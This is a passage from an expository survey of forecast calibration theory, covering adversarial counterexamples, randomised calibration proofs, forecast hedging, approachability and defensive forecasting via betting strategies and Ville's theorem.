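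This account is compatible with Dawid's result that calibrated forecasts must agree, because Höltgen's user needs calibration only on certain sets of days, which many different forecasts can provide. In the air pressure example, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated in the ordinary sense, and so are forecasts of 80% and 20%. Dawid requires calibration on so many selections of days that only one of these two sets of forecasts can meet the requirement.

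Höltgen also uses a calculation about sampling to explain, in part, why past calibration should continue. Suppose that over a large collection of cases, past and future, a method's predictions are too high by 0.2 on average. At most about 11% of all possible samples of 200 cases would show an average error below 0.05, and at most 0.4% of samples of 500 would, so most samples of a reasonable size would reveal the problem. The calculation helps only if the cases seen so far resemble a random sample of the whole, and Höltgen does not claim to have justified induction. That resemblance is plausible for many medical tests and weather models, but the assumption fails if somebody who knows the forecasts chooses the outcomes to prove them wrong.

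## Why exact calibration needs randomised forecasts

An adversary who knows a forecaster's deterministic rule can choose outcomes that keep the forecaster badly miscalibrated forever. The forecaster can prevent this by drawing each forecast at random, as long as the adversary must choose the outcome before seeing the result of the draw.

### Outcomes that defeat every deterministic rule

Oakes proved his theorem by letting nature make it rain with a probability that depends on the forecast but never equals it. After a forecast of $p$, the probability of rain is

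$$f(p) = \begin{cases} p + \tfrac12 & \text{if } p \le \tfrac12, \\ 1 - p & \text{if } p > \tfrac12. \end{cases}$$

The probability of rain can depend on the forecast. For example, it might be 70% after a forecast of 20%, and 20% after a forecast of 80%. If it is $f(p)$ after a forecast of $p$, the days with that forecast behave like independent tosses of a coin with bias $f(p)$, so the frequency of rain on those days approaches $f(p)$ instead of $p$. Oakes was writing about coherent Bayesians, but his argument works for any forecaster whose past record determines the next forecast.

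In the same issue of the journal, Dawid gave a simpler construction that needs no chance at all. The adversary works out the forecast and does the opposite:

$$y_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_t < \tfrac12, \\ 0 & \text{if } p_t \ge \tfrac12. \end{cases}$$

If $p_t$ is below $1/2$, the residual is $1 - p_t$, which is more than $1/2$. If $p_t$ is $1/2$ or more, the residual is $-p_t$, which is at most $-1/2$. Rounds with the same forecast have the same outcome, so their residuals cannot cancel. A forecast value used $n$ times therefore adds at least $n/2$ to the l1 calibration error, and the total over $T$ rounds is at least $T/2$. A forecaster who says 50% every day has an error of exactly $T/2$, because it never rains and every residual is $-1/2$.

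Learning from experience does not help. Dawid's coin-tossing forecaster gives rain a probability of $(r+1)/(n+2)$ after $r$ rainy days out of $n$. She starts at $1/2$ and the day is dry. She then forecasts $1/3$ and it rains, $1/2$ and it is dry, $2/5$ and it rains, and so on. After 100 days it has rained on exactly half of them, and her last fifty forecasts are all within one percentage point of 50%. But all fifty days with a forecast of exactly 50% were dry, and all fifty with a lower forecast were wet. Her l1 error is about 51.

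### Two ways out

Both constructions depend on a jump at $1/2$. If a function $f$ from $[0,1]$ to itself is continuous, then $f(p) = p$ for some $p$, because its graph has to meet the diagonal. If Oakes's $f$ had been continuous, the forecaster could have announced such a $p$ every day and been calibrated. The adversary must therefore react very differently to forecasts of 49.9% and 50.1%, and the measure of error must count those two forecasts separately.

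One remedy is to check the residuals only with continuous test functions, which give similar forecasts similar weight. The coin-tossing forecaster's residuals on wet and dry days then nearly cancel, and her smooth calibration error over the 100 days is below 2. Deterministic rules can meet this weaker standard against any adversary, and defensive forecasting is one way to build them.

The other remedy keeps the l1 error but randomises between two close forecasts, which hides the one the forecaster will use. In *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, Foster (1999) writes that the randomisation "only hides the last digit of the forecast".

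*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) uses the minimax theorem for games to obtain randomised forecasts, and Brouwer's fixed point theorem to obtain deterministic forecasts that pass continuous tests. Both kinds of forecast are easy to find when there are only two possible outcomes. With many outcomes, linear programming can still find the randomised forecasts efficiently, but researchers believe that no method can efficiently find the fixed points needed for deterministic forecasts in every case.

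*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) contains the first proof that randomisation works. Foster and Vohra had circulated a version in 1991. Their original argument was long, and the paper includes a much shorter one that Sergiu Hart found in 1995.

### Hart's minimax proof

Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, later wrote out the argument in full and showed that $N^3$ rounds are enough to guarantee an average error of at most $1/N$. Fix the number of rounds $T$ in advance, and allow the forecaster only the $N$ values

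$$\frac{1}{2N},\ \frac{3}{2N},\ \dots,\ \frac{2N-1}{2N}.$$

Neighbouring values are $1/N$ apart, so every probability lies within $1/(2N)$ of one of them.

Calibration is easy if the adversary has to reveal his strategy before play begins. That strategy may involve chance and may react to everything that has happened, but a forecaster who knows it can calculate, before each round, the probability $q_t$ that the outcome will be 1. She announces the grid value $p_t$ nearest to $q_t$. Her residual then has two parts:

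$$y_t - p_t = (y_t - q_t) + (q_t - p_t).$$

The rounding part $q_t - p_t$ is at most $1/(2N)$ in size, so over $T$ rounds it adds at most $T/(2N)$ to the l1 error.

The remaining part, $y_t - q_t$, is pure luck. Its expected value is zero given the past, and its variance is at most $1/4$. Over the rounds with one particular forecast, these terms form a fair gambler's winnings. If the forecaster uses the value $n$ times on average, the expected square of the sum is at most $n/4$, and the expected absolute sum is therefore at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{n}$. The average numbers of uses add up to $T$ over the $N$ grid values, and the total of the square roots is largest when each value gets $T/N$ uses. Luck therefore adds at most

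$$N \times \tfrac12 \sqrt{T/N} = \tfrac12\sqrt{NT}$$

to the expected l1 error. Dividing both parts by $T$ gives

$$\text{expected average l1 error} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2N} + \frac12\sqrt{\frac{N}{T}} .$$

With $T = N^3$ the second term is also $1/(2N)$, and the sum is $1/N$.

In the real game the adversary reveals nothing, and he may know the forecaster's method. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows how she can still limit her expected loss without knowing his strategy. It applies to any finite game in which one player's loss is the other's gain and both may randomise. If a player can keep her expected loss down to some level whenever she knows the opponent's randomised strategy, she also has a single randomised strategy that does so against every opponent. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, a player who knows the probabilities with which her opponent chooses can at least break even on average.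 There must therefore be a strategy that at least breaks even on average against everyone, and choosing each option with probability one third is such a strategy.

The forecasting game is finite, with $T$ rounds, $N$ possible forecasts and two outcomes per round. If the forecaster knows her opponent's strategy, she can keep the expected average error to at most $1/N$. By the minimax theorem, she therefore has a single randomised strategy that achieves this bound against every opposing strategy.

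With $N = 10$, the average error is at most 0.1 after 1,000 rounds. An error of at most 0.01 takes a million rounds. The cumulative l1 error is at most $T^{2/3}$, a rate that later work has improved.

The proof gives the forecaster no practical way to compute tomorrow's forecast. Her randomised strategy is a probability distribution over complete plans, each of which assigns a forecast to every possible record of past outcomes. With ten possible forecasts and 1,000 rounds, there are $2^{1000} - 1$ such records and ten choices for each, which makes far too many plans for anyone to list them and search for the right distribution.

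### Solving one round at a time

In *An Easier Way to Calibrate*, Fudenberg and Levine (1999) made the calculation manageable by applying the minimax theorem to each round separately. Their forecaster first uses every forecast on a finite grid $K$ times. From then on, she keeps a running total low. Each forecast value contributes its number of uses times the square of its average residual. This total divided by the number of rounds is the calibration score.

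Suppose she has used the value $p$ on $n$ rounds, with average residual $e$, and now uses it once more, with residual $r$. The cost rises by

$$2er - e^2 + \frac{(e-r)^2}{n+1}.$$

The last term is at most $1/(n+1)$, which is small once $p$ has had enough uses. For the other two terms, imagine again that the forecaster knows the chance $q$ of rain and chooses the nearest $p$ on the grid. The expected value of $r$ is then $q - p$, and

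$$2e(q-p) - e^2 \;\le\; (q-p)^2 ,$$

because the difference between the two sides is the square $(q - p - e)^2$. If $\lambda$ is the greatest distance from any probability to the grid, the cost rises on average by no more than $\lambda^2 + 1/(K+1)$ per round.

By the minimax theorem, some random choice of forecast achieves the same bound when the forecaster does not know $q$. The game now has only one row for each forecast and one column for each outcome, so solving it is a small linear programming problem. With probability one, the calibration score eventually stays close to or below $\lambda^2 + 1/(K+1)$. For forecasts of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, with 400 initial uses of each, this bound is about 0.005.

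Fudenberg and Levine also allow any finite number of outcomes, so the same method can forecast sun, rain or snow. Their proof doesn't give a formula for the random choice, but there is a simple one for two outcomes.

### Mixing two neighbouring forecasts

Foster and Hart call their method forecast hedging. It chooses each forecast so that the new residual tends to offset the old ones, without trying to predict the weather. They suggest "backcasting" as a better name than "forecasting" for what such a method does.

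For each value $x$ on the grid $0, 1/N, 2/N, \dots, 1$, let the gap $G(x)$ be the sum of the residuals on the rounds with forecast $x$. Suppose that $G(0.3) = +2$ and $G(0.4) = -3$. It has then rained on two more of the 30% days than the forecasts implied, and on three fewer of the 40% days. An adversary who knew the next forecast in advance would widen the gap by choosing rain if the forecast was 30% and a dry day if it was 40%.

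The forecaster instead draws one of the two at random, with weights that make the average gap zero:

$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times (-3) = 0 .$$

The forecaster says 30% with probability 0.6 and 40% with probability 0.4. Foster and Hart measure progress by the sum of the squared gaps. These two values contribute $4 + 9 = 13$ to that sum.

| Forecast drawn | Change if it rains | Change if it is dry |
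|---|---|---|
| 30% (probability 0.6) | gap 2 → 2.7, square rises by 3.29 | gap 2 → 1.7, square falls by 1.11 |
| 40% (probability 0.4) | gap −3 → −2.4, square falls by 3.24 | gap −3 → −3.4, square rises by 2.56 |
| Expected change | rises by 0.678 | rises by 0.358 |

The adversary could have raised the sum by 3.29 if she had always said 30%, and by 2.56 if she had always said 40%. Against the mixture, he can raise it by only 0.678 on average.

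If some gap is exactly zero, as it is for a forecast she has never used, the forecaster announces that value. Otherwise she can always find such a pair. The gap at 0 cannot be negative, since a residual there is either 0 or 1, and the gap at 1 cannot be positive. Since no gap is zero, the gap at 0 is positive and the gap at 1 is negative, so some value with a positive gap has a right-hand neighbour with a negative one.

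The expected rise has two sources. The first is the squares of the new residuals, which contribute 0.438 if it rains and 0.118 if it doesn't. These squares add at most 1 per round, so at most $T$ in all. That is negligible, because an l1 error proportional to $T$ requires a sum of squares proportional to $T^2$. The second source is the grid, which contributes the other 0.24. In general this part is $2 w\,G(c_1)(c_2 - c_1)$, where $c_1$ is the lower forecast, $w$ its probability and $c_2$ the upper forecast. It would be zero if the two forecasts were equal, but on a fixed grid it grows with the spacing between grid points and leaves a long-run average error of order $1/\sqrt N$.

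Foster and Hart reduce that error by using average residuals instead of total gaps. If the forecaster has said 30% on 20 days and 40% on 10 days, the gaps of $+2$ and $-3$ are average residuals of $+0.1$ and $-0.3$. The weights are then 0.75 and 0.25, since $0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.25 \times 0.3$. With these weights the expected value of $2er$ in Fudenberg and Levine's formula is the expected value of $|e|/N$, whatever the outcome. That is at most $1/(4N^2)$ plus the expected value of $e^2$, and the formula's $-e^2$ cancels the latter. Adding up the rounds gives

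$$\text{expected calibration score} \;\le\; \frac{1}{4N^2} + \frac{(N+1)(1+\ln T)}{T} .$$

The expected average l1 error is at most the square root of this. When forecasts are multiples of 10% and there are a million rounds, the bound is about 0.052. As the number of rounds grows, it tends to $1/(2N)$, which is 0.05 here. No method can guarantee a lower long-run error on that grid, because if it rains with probability 5% every day, every forecast on the grid is off by at least five percentage points. With a grid of about $T^{1/3}$ values, the procedure matches the rate in Hart's existence proof apart from a logarithmic factor, and each forecast takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

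### Calibration as a case of approachability

The idea of randomising between two neighbouring forecasts is older than forecast hedging. Foster used it in his 1999 proof, with an algorithm almost identical to the first one he and Vohra found in 1991. He added a short explanation of why it works, based on a theorem David Blackwell published in 1956.

Blackwell studied repeated games in which each round's payoff is a list of numbers, or vector, instead of a single number. The player chooses $i$, the opponent chooses $j$, and the payoff is $c(i,j)$. The player wants the average payoff to approach a target set $C$, which is closed and convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. For a possible average $a$ outside $C$, let $b$ be the point of $C$ closest to it. The player can force the average towards $C$, whatever the opponent does, exactly when for every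 such $a$ there are probabilities $w(i)$ with

$$\sum_i w(i)\,\big(c(i,j) - b\big)\cdot(a - b) \;\le\; 0 \qquad \text{for every } j .$$

The plane through $b$ at right angles to the line from $b$ to $a$ separates $a$ from $C$. The condition requires the expected payoff of the next round to lie on $C$'s side of this plane, or on the plane itself, so that it pulls the average towards $C$. The player wins by using, on each round, the probabilities that satisfy the condition for the current average. This theorem later proved equivalent to the existence of no-regret learning methods.

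To apply Blackwell's approachability theorem, Foster divides the range of probabilities into $m$ equal intervals and uses their midpoints as forecasts. With ten intervals, a forecast of 35% represents the interval 30–40%, and the forecaster tries to keep the frequency of rain on the 35% days inside it. Each forecast has an excess, which is positive if the frequency is above the interval, and a deficit, which is positive if the frequency is below it. These $2m$ numbers form the payoff vector, and the target set consists of the vectors with no positive entry. Once the average payoff vector is close to the target set, every forecast is within about $1/(2m)$ of its frequency, except forecasts used too rarely to affect the average much.

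If some forecast has its frequency inside its own interval, the forecaster uses it. Otherwise she looks for two neighbours, the lower with an excess and the upper with a deficit. Suppose it has rained on 11 of 20 days at 35% and on 6 of 20 days at 45%. A frequency of 40%, the border between the two intervals, would have meant eight rainy days in each group. The lower forecast therefore has an excess of three days and the upper a deficit of two. Foster's rule says 35% with probability 2/5 and 45% with probability 3/5. If it rains, the excess grows by 0.6 or the deficit shrinks by 0.6, and weighting these changes by the current excess and deficit gives

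$$\tfrac25 \times 3 \times 0.6 \;-\; \tfrac35 \times 2 \times 0.6 = 0 .$$

The same cancellation occurs if the day is dry, with 0.4 in place of 0.6 and the signs reversed. The cancellation is exact because both groups are measured from the same border, so Blackwell's condition holds with equality and calibration follows from his theorem.

*A Geometric Proof of Calibration* (2009) used Blackwell's theorem to prove, in about ten lines, that calibrated forecasters exist for any finite number of outcomes.

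### If the adversary sees the draw

All these methods assume that the adversary chooses the outcome without knowing the forecast drawn on that round, though he may know everything else. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) defines the game so that he even sees the probabilities of the current draw before he acts. In the example, he may know that the forecaster will say 30% with probability 0.6 and 40% with probability 0.4, but not which of the two will be drawn.

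If he sees the drawn forecast, randomisation gives no protection, just as choosing rock, paper or scissors with equal probability doesn't help against an opponent who sees your hand first. He can make it rain after 30% and stay dry after 40%, so that the gap of $+2$ becomes $+2.7$ or the gap of $-3$ becomes $-3.4$. He can also apply Dawid's rule to the drawn forecast and force an l1 error of at least $T/2$, however the forecaster randomises.

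Randomising therefore cannot protect a forecaster if the finance minister sees the published odds of a tax rise before deciding on it. The forecaster could keep the draw secret until nobody can affect the outcome, but by then the forecast may be of little use. Deterministic forecasts that pass continuous tests do not have this weakness. Foster and Hart point out that hedging works with certainty for deterministic forecasts but only on average for randomised ones.

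### The limit set by a fixed grid

A forecaster who draws each forecast from a grid of fixed spacing cannot bring the calibration error to zero, even if the draw is secret. V'yugin's *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) adapts the contrarian rule to an adversary who knows only the probabilities of the draw. The adversary makes the day dry if the forecast is more likely than not to be above 50%, and makes it rain otherwise.

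Suppose the forecaster says 45% or 55% with equal probability. The probability of a forecast above 50% is then no more than one half, so it rains. The expected residual is $0.5 \times 0.55 = 0.275$ for forecasts up to 50% and $0.5 \times 0.45 = 0.225$ for forecasts above 50%. The first is larger by 0.05, half the distance between the two forecast values.

V'yugin shows that if possible forecasts are always at least $\Delta$ apart, then on every round the expected residual of the low forecasts exceeds that of the high ones by at least $\Delta/2$, whether the day is wet or dry. The gap between the two groups' total residuals therefore grows by at least $\Delta/2$ per round on average. In the long run, at least one of the two totals must repeatedly reach an average size of about $\Delta/4$ per round or more, which is 0.025 when forecasts are ten percentage points apart.

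The forecaster can't avoid this by shifting the grid from day to day, because the argument assumes only a minimum distance between the values possible on each day. To drive the error to zero, she must keep refining the grid as the record grows. Vovk and Shafer had proved that randomised forecasts can pass very general statistical tests, and V'yugin's result shows that passing them also requires increasingly precise forecasts.

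### Announcing two forecasts at once

Gupta and Ramdas keep the forecaster deterministic but let her announce two neighbouring values, for example 35% and 45%. Only the one closer to the outcome is recorded. If it rains, the day counts as a 45% day, and if it is dry, as a 35% day. The two values must be close together, since otherwise she could announce 0% and 100% every day and never be wrong.

Their algorithm finds the same pair as Foster's, with an excess of rain at the lower value and a deficit at the upper one. A rainy day then goes into the upper group and reduces its deficit, while a dry day goes into the lower group and reduces its excess. Foster's random draw improves the record only on average, but here either outcome improves it, so the adversary gains nothing from seeing the announcement.

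This gives a much stronger bound. A group whose frequency is inside its interval can leave it through a single new day, and after that the algorithm adds only days that move it back. The amount by which any group exceeds its tolerance therefore never adds up to more than one, and over $m$ groups

$$\text{average l1 error} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2m} + \frac{m}{T} .$$

With ten groups and 1,000 rounds, the error is at most 0.06. Gupta and Ramdas prove that in the ordinary game with randomised forecasts, the adversary can prevent the expected error beyond the tolerance $1/(2m)$ from shrinking faster than $1/\sqrt T$.

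They interpret the pair as an interval forecast, "between 35% and 45%", or as the slightly different prices at which a bookmaker would buy and sell the same bet. Most people would find such a forecast almost as useful as a single number. But the guarantee applies to the values recorded after the outcome, so it need not rain on about 40% of the days when the announced forecast is "between 35% and 45%". If an adversary makes it rain exactly when the midpoint of the announced interval is below 50%, it rains on every one of those days. The algorithm still achieves its bound, because it records those rainy days under 45%, together with dry days on which it announced a different interval.

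## How defensive forecasting turns a betting test into a forecaster

A forecaster can pass any test that treats nearly equal forecasts alike, even if she cannot keep her forecasts secret. In defensive forecasting, a general method for doing this, she describes the test as a gambler's betting strategy and chooses each forecast so that the gambler cannot profit from it.

### Testing forecasts by betting

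A probability can serve as a price. Someone who gives rain a 30% chance should think 0.30 a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. Vovk and colleagues add a third player to the forecasting game, an imaginary gambler called Skeptic, who trades such tickets at the forecaster's prices. He starts with capital $K_0 = 1$. After hearing the forecast $p_t$ he buys $s_t$ tickets, or sells them if $s_t$ is negative, and the outcome then changes his capital to

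$$K_t = K_{t-1} + s_t\,(y_t - p_t).$$

Skeptic may never risk going into debt. Otherwise he could recover any loss by borrowing money and betting more. With this rule, his capital measures the evidence against the forecasts, because he is unlikely to grow rich by betting at fair prices without risking more than he started with.

Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance on each of 100 days, and Skeptic suspects that this is too low. Before the first day he decides to buy 0.7 tickets per unit of capital every time. A rainy day then multiplies his capital by $1 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 1.49$, and a dry day multiplies it by $1 - 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.79$. If it rains on 45 of the days, in whatever order, he ends with

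$$1.49^{45} \times 0.79^{55} \approx 145.$$

If it rains on 30 days, as the forecasts imply, he loses about 99% of his money. He profits only if it rains on at least 38. He has to choose the stake before seeing the weather, because anyone who bets afterward can get rich at almost any prices.

### Ville's theorem

In 1939 Jean Ville showed that betting is as powerful as ordinary statistical testing. Suppose first that the forecasts are right, meaning that the outcomes come from some probability distribution $P$ and each $p_t$ is the probability that $P$ gives to rain after the outcomes so far. Every ticket then has a fair price, so Skeptic's expected capital stays at 1 however he bets. If his probability of ever reaching capital $C$ were above $1/C$, he could raise his expected capital above 1 by planning to stop betting when he got there. The probability that he ever reaches $C$ is therefore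 at most $1/C$.

In the example, if the forecasts are right, Skeptic has at most a 0.7% chance of multiplying his capital by 145 or more. An ordinary test would count more strongly against the forecasts, since the chance of 45 or more rainy days is only about 0.1%. But that calculation assumes a number of days fixed in advance, while the 0.7% limit holds even if Skeptic watches his capital and stops whenever he likes.

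Conversely, Skeptic can turn any statistical test of $P$ into a bet. Such a test names an improbable event $A$ in advance and rejects $P$ if $A$ happens. Skeptic can arrange his bets so that his capital after $t$ rounds is

$$K_t = \frac{P(A \mid y_1, \dots, y_t)}{P(A)} .$$

This ratio starts at 1, never becomes negative and ends at $1/P(A)$ if $A$ happens. To make his capital follow it, Skeptic works out before each round how much the ratio would differ between a rainy and a dry day, and buys that number of tickets. For example, a test might reject the 30% forecasts if it rains on each of the first three days, which has probability 0.027 under those forecasts. Skeptic then bets all his capital on rain each day. Each rainy day multiplies it by $1/0.3$, so three bring it to $1/0.027$, or about 37, but he loses everything if any of the three days is dry.

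This construction works for events that are settled after a fixed number of rounds. Ville's theorem also covers events that depend on the whole infinite sequence. If $P(A) = 0$, Skeptic can bet in a way that makes him infinitely rich whenever $A$ happens.

Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, give an example of a pattern that von Mises's selection rules miss but a gambler can exploit. The pattern violates the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how widely the running frequency must keep fluctuating around the probability. Betting also works when there is no distribution $P$ to test, because the only forecasts that affect Skeptic's capital are the ones announced, so the forecaster may change her methods every day.

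Skeptic can run several tests at once by dividing his capital among separate accounts. If he splits it equally between ten strategies and one of them multiplies its share by 145, he has at least 14.5 times his starting capital. A forecaster who wants to pass all ten tests therefore needs to defeat only the combined strategy, although the same proportional gain in one account raises the total by less as the number of accounts grows.

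### A price at which Skeptic does not bet

So far Skeptic has placed his bet after hearing the forecast. Now suppose he must announce, before the forecast, how many tickets he would buy at every possible price $p$. His announcement is a function $S_t(p)$, like a demand curve. The forecaster then names $p_t$, the adversary sees it and chooses $y_t$, and Skeptic gains $S_t(p_t)(y_t - p_t)$.

The central theorem of Vovk and colleagues states that if every $S_t$ is continuous, the forecaster can ensure that

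$$K_0 \ge K_1 \ge K_2 \ge \dots$$

whatever Skeptic and the adversary do. To prove it, they give her a rule for each of three cases:

- If $S_t(p) = 0$ for some $p$, she announces that $p$. Skeptic buys nothing, so his capital does not change.
- If $S_t$ is positive everywhere, she announces 1. Skeptic pays 1 for each ticket and gets back at most 1.
- If $S_t$ is negative everywhere, she announces 0. Skeptic gives tickets away and may have to pay out on them.

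There is no fourth case, because a continuous function that takes both signs must be zero somewhere in between.

Suppose Skeptic has good reason to think that the chance of rain is 40%. He might buy tickets at lower prices and sell them at higher ones, with $S_t(p) = 0.4 - p$. The forecaster then says 40%. She doesn't need to know his reasons, because his demand curve shows the price at which he has no advantage.

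Forecaster can find a root by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1 and keeping a half on which $S_t$ changes sign. Ten halvings locate a root to within a thousandth. An approximate root is enough, because Skeptic can gain at most $|S_t(p_t)|$ on round $t$. If she keeps this bound below $\varepsilon/2^t$ on every round, his gains over the whole game add up to less than $\varepsilon$.

Together with Ville's theorem, the proof gives a general recipe for forecasting, which Vovk (2006) presents as a research programme in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*. The forecaster chooses a property that good forecasts should have and finds a continuous betting strategy that makes Skeptic rich whenever the forecasts lack it. The forecaster then chooses each forecast so that this strategy never gains. The forecasts will have the property for every sequence of outcomes, even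 if the adversary sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. In a 2001 book, Shafer and Vovk had already constructed suitable betting strategies for many classical laws of probability.

### Why the stakes must be continuous

Without continuity the theorem fails. Vovk and Shafer consider a Skeptic who buys $K_{t-1}/(1-p_t)$ tickets if the forecast is below 50% and sells $K_{t-1}/p_t$ tickets otherwise. If the adversary makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, this Skeptic doubles his capital on every round and has over a million times his starting capital after twenty. His demand jumps from almost $+2K_{t-1}$ to $-2K_{t-1}$ at a price of one half and is never zero.

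If the bettor replaces the jump with a steep line between 49.9% and 50.1%, his demand is zero at some price in between. The forecaster announces that price, and the bettor gains nothing.

Vovk and Shafer defend allowing only continuous stakes by arguing that no computer can carry out a discontinuous strategy. A program that reads a forecast digit by digit as 0.4999… may never determine whether the number is below one half. Vovk and his co-authors also conjecture that every natural result of classical probability theory leads to a continuous betting strategy.

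The argument from computation is weaker for published forecasts, which have only a few digits, because anyone can tell 49% from 50%. If the forecaster has to use whole percentages, there may be no root among them, and Skeptic can profit from the rounding. The theorem's guarantee therefore applies only to forecasters who are allowed to use as many digits as the test requires.

### Repeating the last outcome

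Overall bias is the easiest property to test. A Skeptic who suspects that the forecasts are too low on average buys $\varepsilon$ tickets per unit of capital on every round, as in the 145-fold example. Since he buys at every price, the defensive forecaster always says 100%, which is never too low but is useless as a forecast.

To test for bias in both directions, Skeptic splits his capital into two equal accounts, buying tickets with one and selling them with the other. His total stake is $\varepsilon$ times the difference between the accounts, which still does not depend on the price. The forecaster therefore says 100% if the buying account is ahead and 0% if the selling account is ahead. When $\varepsilon$ is very small, this depends only on the sum of the residuals so far,

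$$R_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} (y_i - p_i).$$

She says 100% after a positive sum and 0% after a negative one. If the sum is zero, any forecast will do.

Perdomo and Recht derive almost the same rule from the identity

$$R_t^2 = R_{t-1}^2 + 2R_{t-1}(y_t - p_t) + (y_t - p_t)^2 .$$

The middle term is what Skeptic would gain by buying $2R_{t-1}$ tickets. If it is never positive, $R_T^2$ is at most $T$, so the average residual is at most $1/\sqrt T$ in absolute value.

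The actual error is much smaller. Suppose the forecaster starts with 0% and also says 0% whenever the sum is zero. After the first day, $R_1 = y_1$. If it rained, the sum is 1 and she says 100%, and if it was dry, the sum is 0 and she says 0%, so her second forecast is $y_1$ either way. If she has repeated the previous outcome every day so far, all the terms in the sum cancel except the last outcome, so $R_t = y_t$, and she repeats $y_t$ next for the same reason. She therefore predicts each day that tomorrow will be like today.

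Whether the forecaster always repeats the last outcome depends on how she breaks ties. Perdomo and Recht also describe their forecaster this way, but under their printed rule she forecasts 100% when the sum is zero. This rule differs from repetition only once, on the day after the first dry day. The difference is harmless, since the sum never exceeds 1 in absolute value under either rule. Vovk avoids ties by starting with 50% and then repeating outcomes, which keeps the sum at $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$. No forecaster can guarantee an absolute value below one half, because the two possible outcomes of the last round lead to sums that differ by 1.

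On this test, repeating the last outcome does better than forecasting the true probabilities. Over 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the absolute value of the sum is typically about 50 for a forecaster who always says 50%, and one half for Vovk's repeater. But the repeater is certain of every toss after the first and wrong about half the time. If wet and dry days alternate, she is wrong every day after the first, and her l1 calibration error is about $T$, the maximum.

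These forecasts are poor because the test is weak. Skeptic stakes the same amount at every price, so he fails to take free rain tickets when the forecast is 0%. Suppose he instead buys $10(1-2p)$ tickets at price $p$. He then buys tickets when they are free and sells them when they cost 1, so he cannot lose at either price. This stake is zero only at 50%, so a forecaster who defends only against this strategy says 50% every day, which is no better if it usually rains.

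Adding the two stakes gives more sensible forecasts. If Skeptic buys $R_{t-1} + 10(1-2p)$ tickets, his demand is zero at

$$p_t = \frac12 + \frac{R_{t-1}}{20} .$$

If it rains on 80% of days, the residuals are mostly positive at first and their sum grows. When the sum reaches about 6, the forecast is 80% and the residuals begin to cancel. The forecasts then stay around 80%, although nobody told the forecaster how often it rains.

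### Calibration as a betting strategy

To test calibration near 30%, Skeptic should bet only when the forecast is close to 30%. Vovk and colleagues give him a continuous weight $I(p)$, which might fall in a straight line from 1 at 30% to 0 at 20% and 40%. Skeptic stakes the fraction $\varepsilon I(p)$ of his capital, where $\varepsilon$ is at most $1/2$, so after $T$ rounds he has

$$K_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \big(1 + \varepsilon\, I(p_t)(y_t - p_t)\big).$$

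Suppose this is at most $C$. We take logarithms and use the inequality $\ln(1+x) \ge x - x^2$, which holds for $|x| \le 1/2$. This gives

$$\varepsilon \sum_t I(p_t)(y_t - p_t) - \varepsilon^2 \sum_t I(p_t)^2 (y_t - p_t)^2 \le \ln C .$$

Each term of the second sum is at most $I(p_t)$. Let $N = \sum_t I(p_t)$, which is roughly the number of forecasts near 30%. Dividing by $\varepsilon N$ gives

$$\frac1N \sum_t I(p_t)(y_t - p_t) \;\le\; \frac{\ln C}{\varepsilon N} + \varepsilon .$$

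So if there were many days with forecasts near 30% and Skeptic has not become rich, it cannot have rained much more often than forecast on those days. To test whether it rained too rarely, Skeptic uses a second account to sell tickets in the same way.

To cover the whole range, Skeptic can use eleven such weights, centred on 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%, with two accounts for each. His combined stake is continuous, so the forecaster can prevent his total capital from ever exceeding 1. Each of the 22 accounts starts with $1/22$ and none can become negative, so no account can grow more than 22-fold. The inequality therefore holds for every account with $C = 22$. If $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and the forecasts near some value have a total weight of 10,000, the average residual there is at most

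$$\frac{\ln 22}{0.02 \times 10{,}000} + 0.02 \approx 0.035$$

in absolute value, or about 3.5 percentage points, whatever the weather does.

The weights here are broad, so a forecast of 36% still counts partly towards the 30% group. Narrower weights give a stricter check. Using 101 centres increases the number of accounts to 202, but for the same total weight the bound rises only from 0.035 to about 0.047, because it depends on the number of accounts only through its logarithm. However, each centre then gets fewer forecasts and takes longer to reach that weight.

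For very small $\varepsilon$ the forecast is easy to work out. Let $G_j$ be the weighted sum of past residuals around the $j$th centre, and $I_j$ the weight for that centre. Skeptic's stake is then nearly proportional to

$$\sum_j G_j\, I_j(p) .$$

Suppose the sum is $+2$ around 30% and $-3$ around 40%. A forecast of 34% has weight 0.6 at the 30% centre and 0.4 at the 40% centre. The weighted total is $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 3 = 0$, so the forecaster chooses 34%. Vovk and his co-authors developed this limiting case into the K29 algorithm, which uses a kernel to measure how similar two forecasts are.

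The adversary who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50% cannot break this guarantee. If Skeptic's tests include arbitrarily narrow weights, the defensive forecasts approach 50%, and the residuals on wet and dry days nearly cancel in every continuous test, as they do for the coin-tossing forecaster. An observer who reads the forecasts to a fixed number of digits cannot detect the pattern either.

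### Levin's lemma

Takemura proved the theorem about Skeptic's capital in 2004, but Leonid Levin, a member of Andrei Kolmogorov's school of probability, had stated the essential idea in 1976. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, credits Levin with the idea and notes that Sham Kakade and Dean Foster also rediscovered it in 2004.

Levin considered a single forecast for an entire infinite sequence of outcomes $\omega$. The forecast is a probability distribution $P$ over all such sequences. A test of randomness is a function $t(\omega, P)$ that is never negative and whose average under $P$ is at most 1, for every $P$. We can think of it as the amount Skeptic receives from a bet that costs him 1. The test must also be lower semicontinuous, which means that a small change in $\omega$ or $P$ can raise its value abruptly but cannot lower it abruptly. Levin's lemma states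 that for every such test there is a distribution $P$ with

$$t(\omega, P) \le 1 \quad \text{for every sequence } \omega .$$

Whatever happens, Skeptic does not make a profit.

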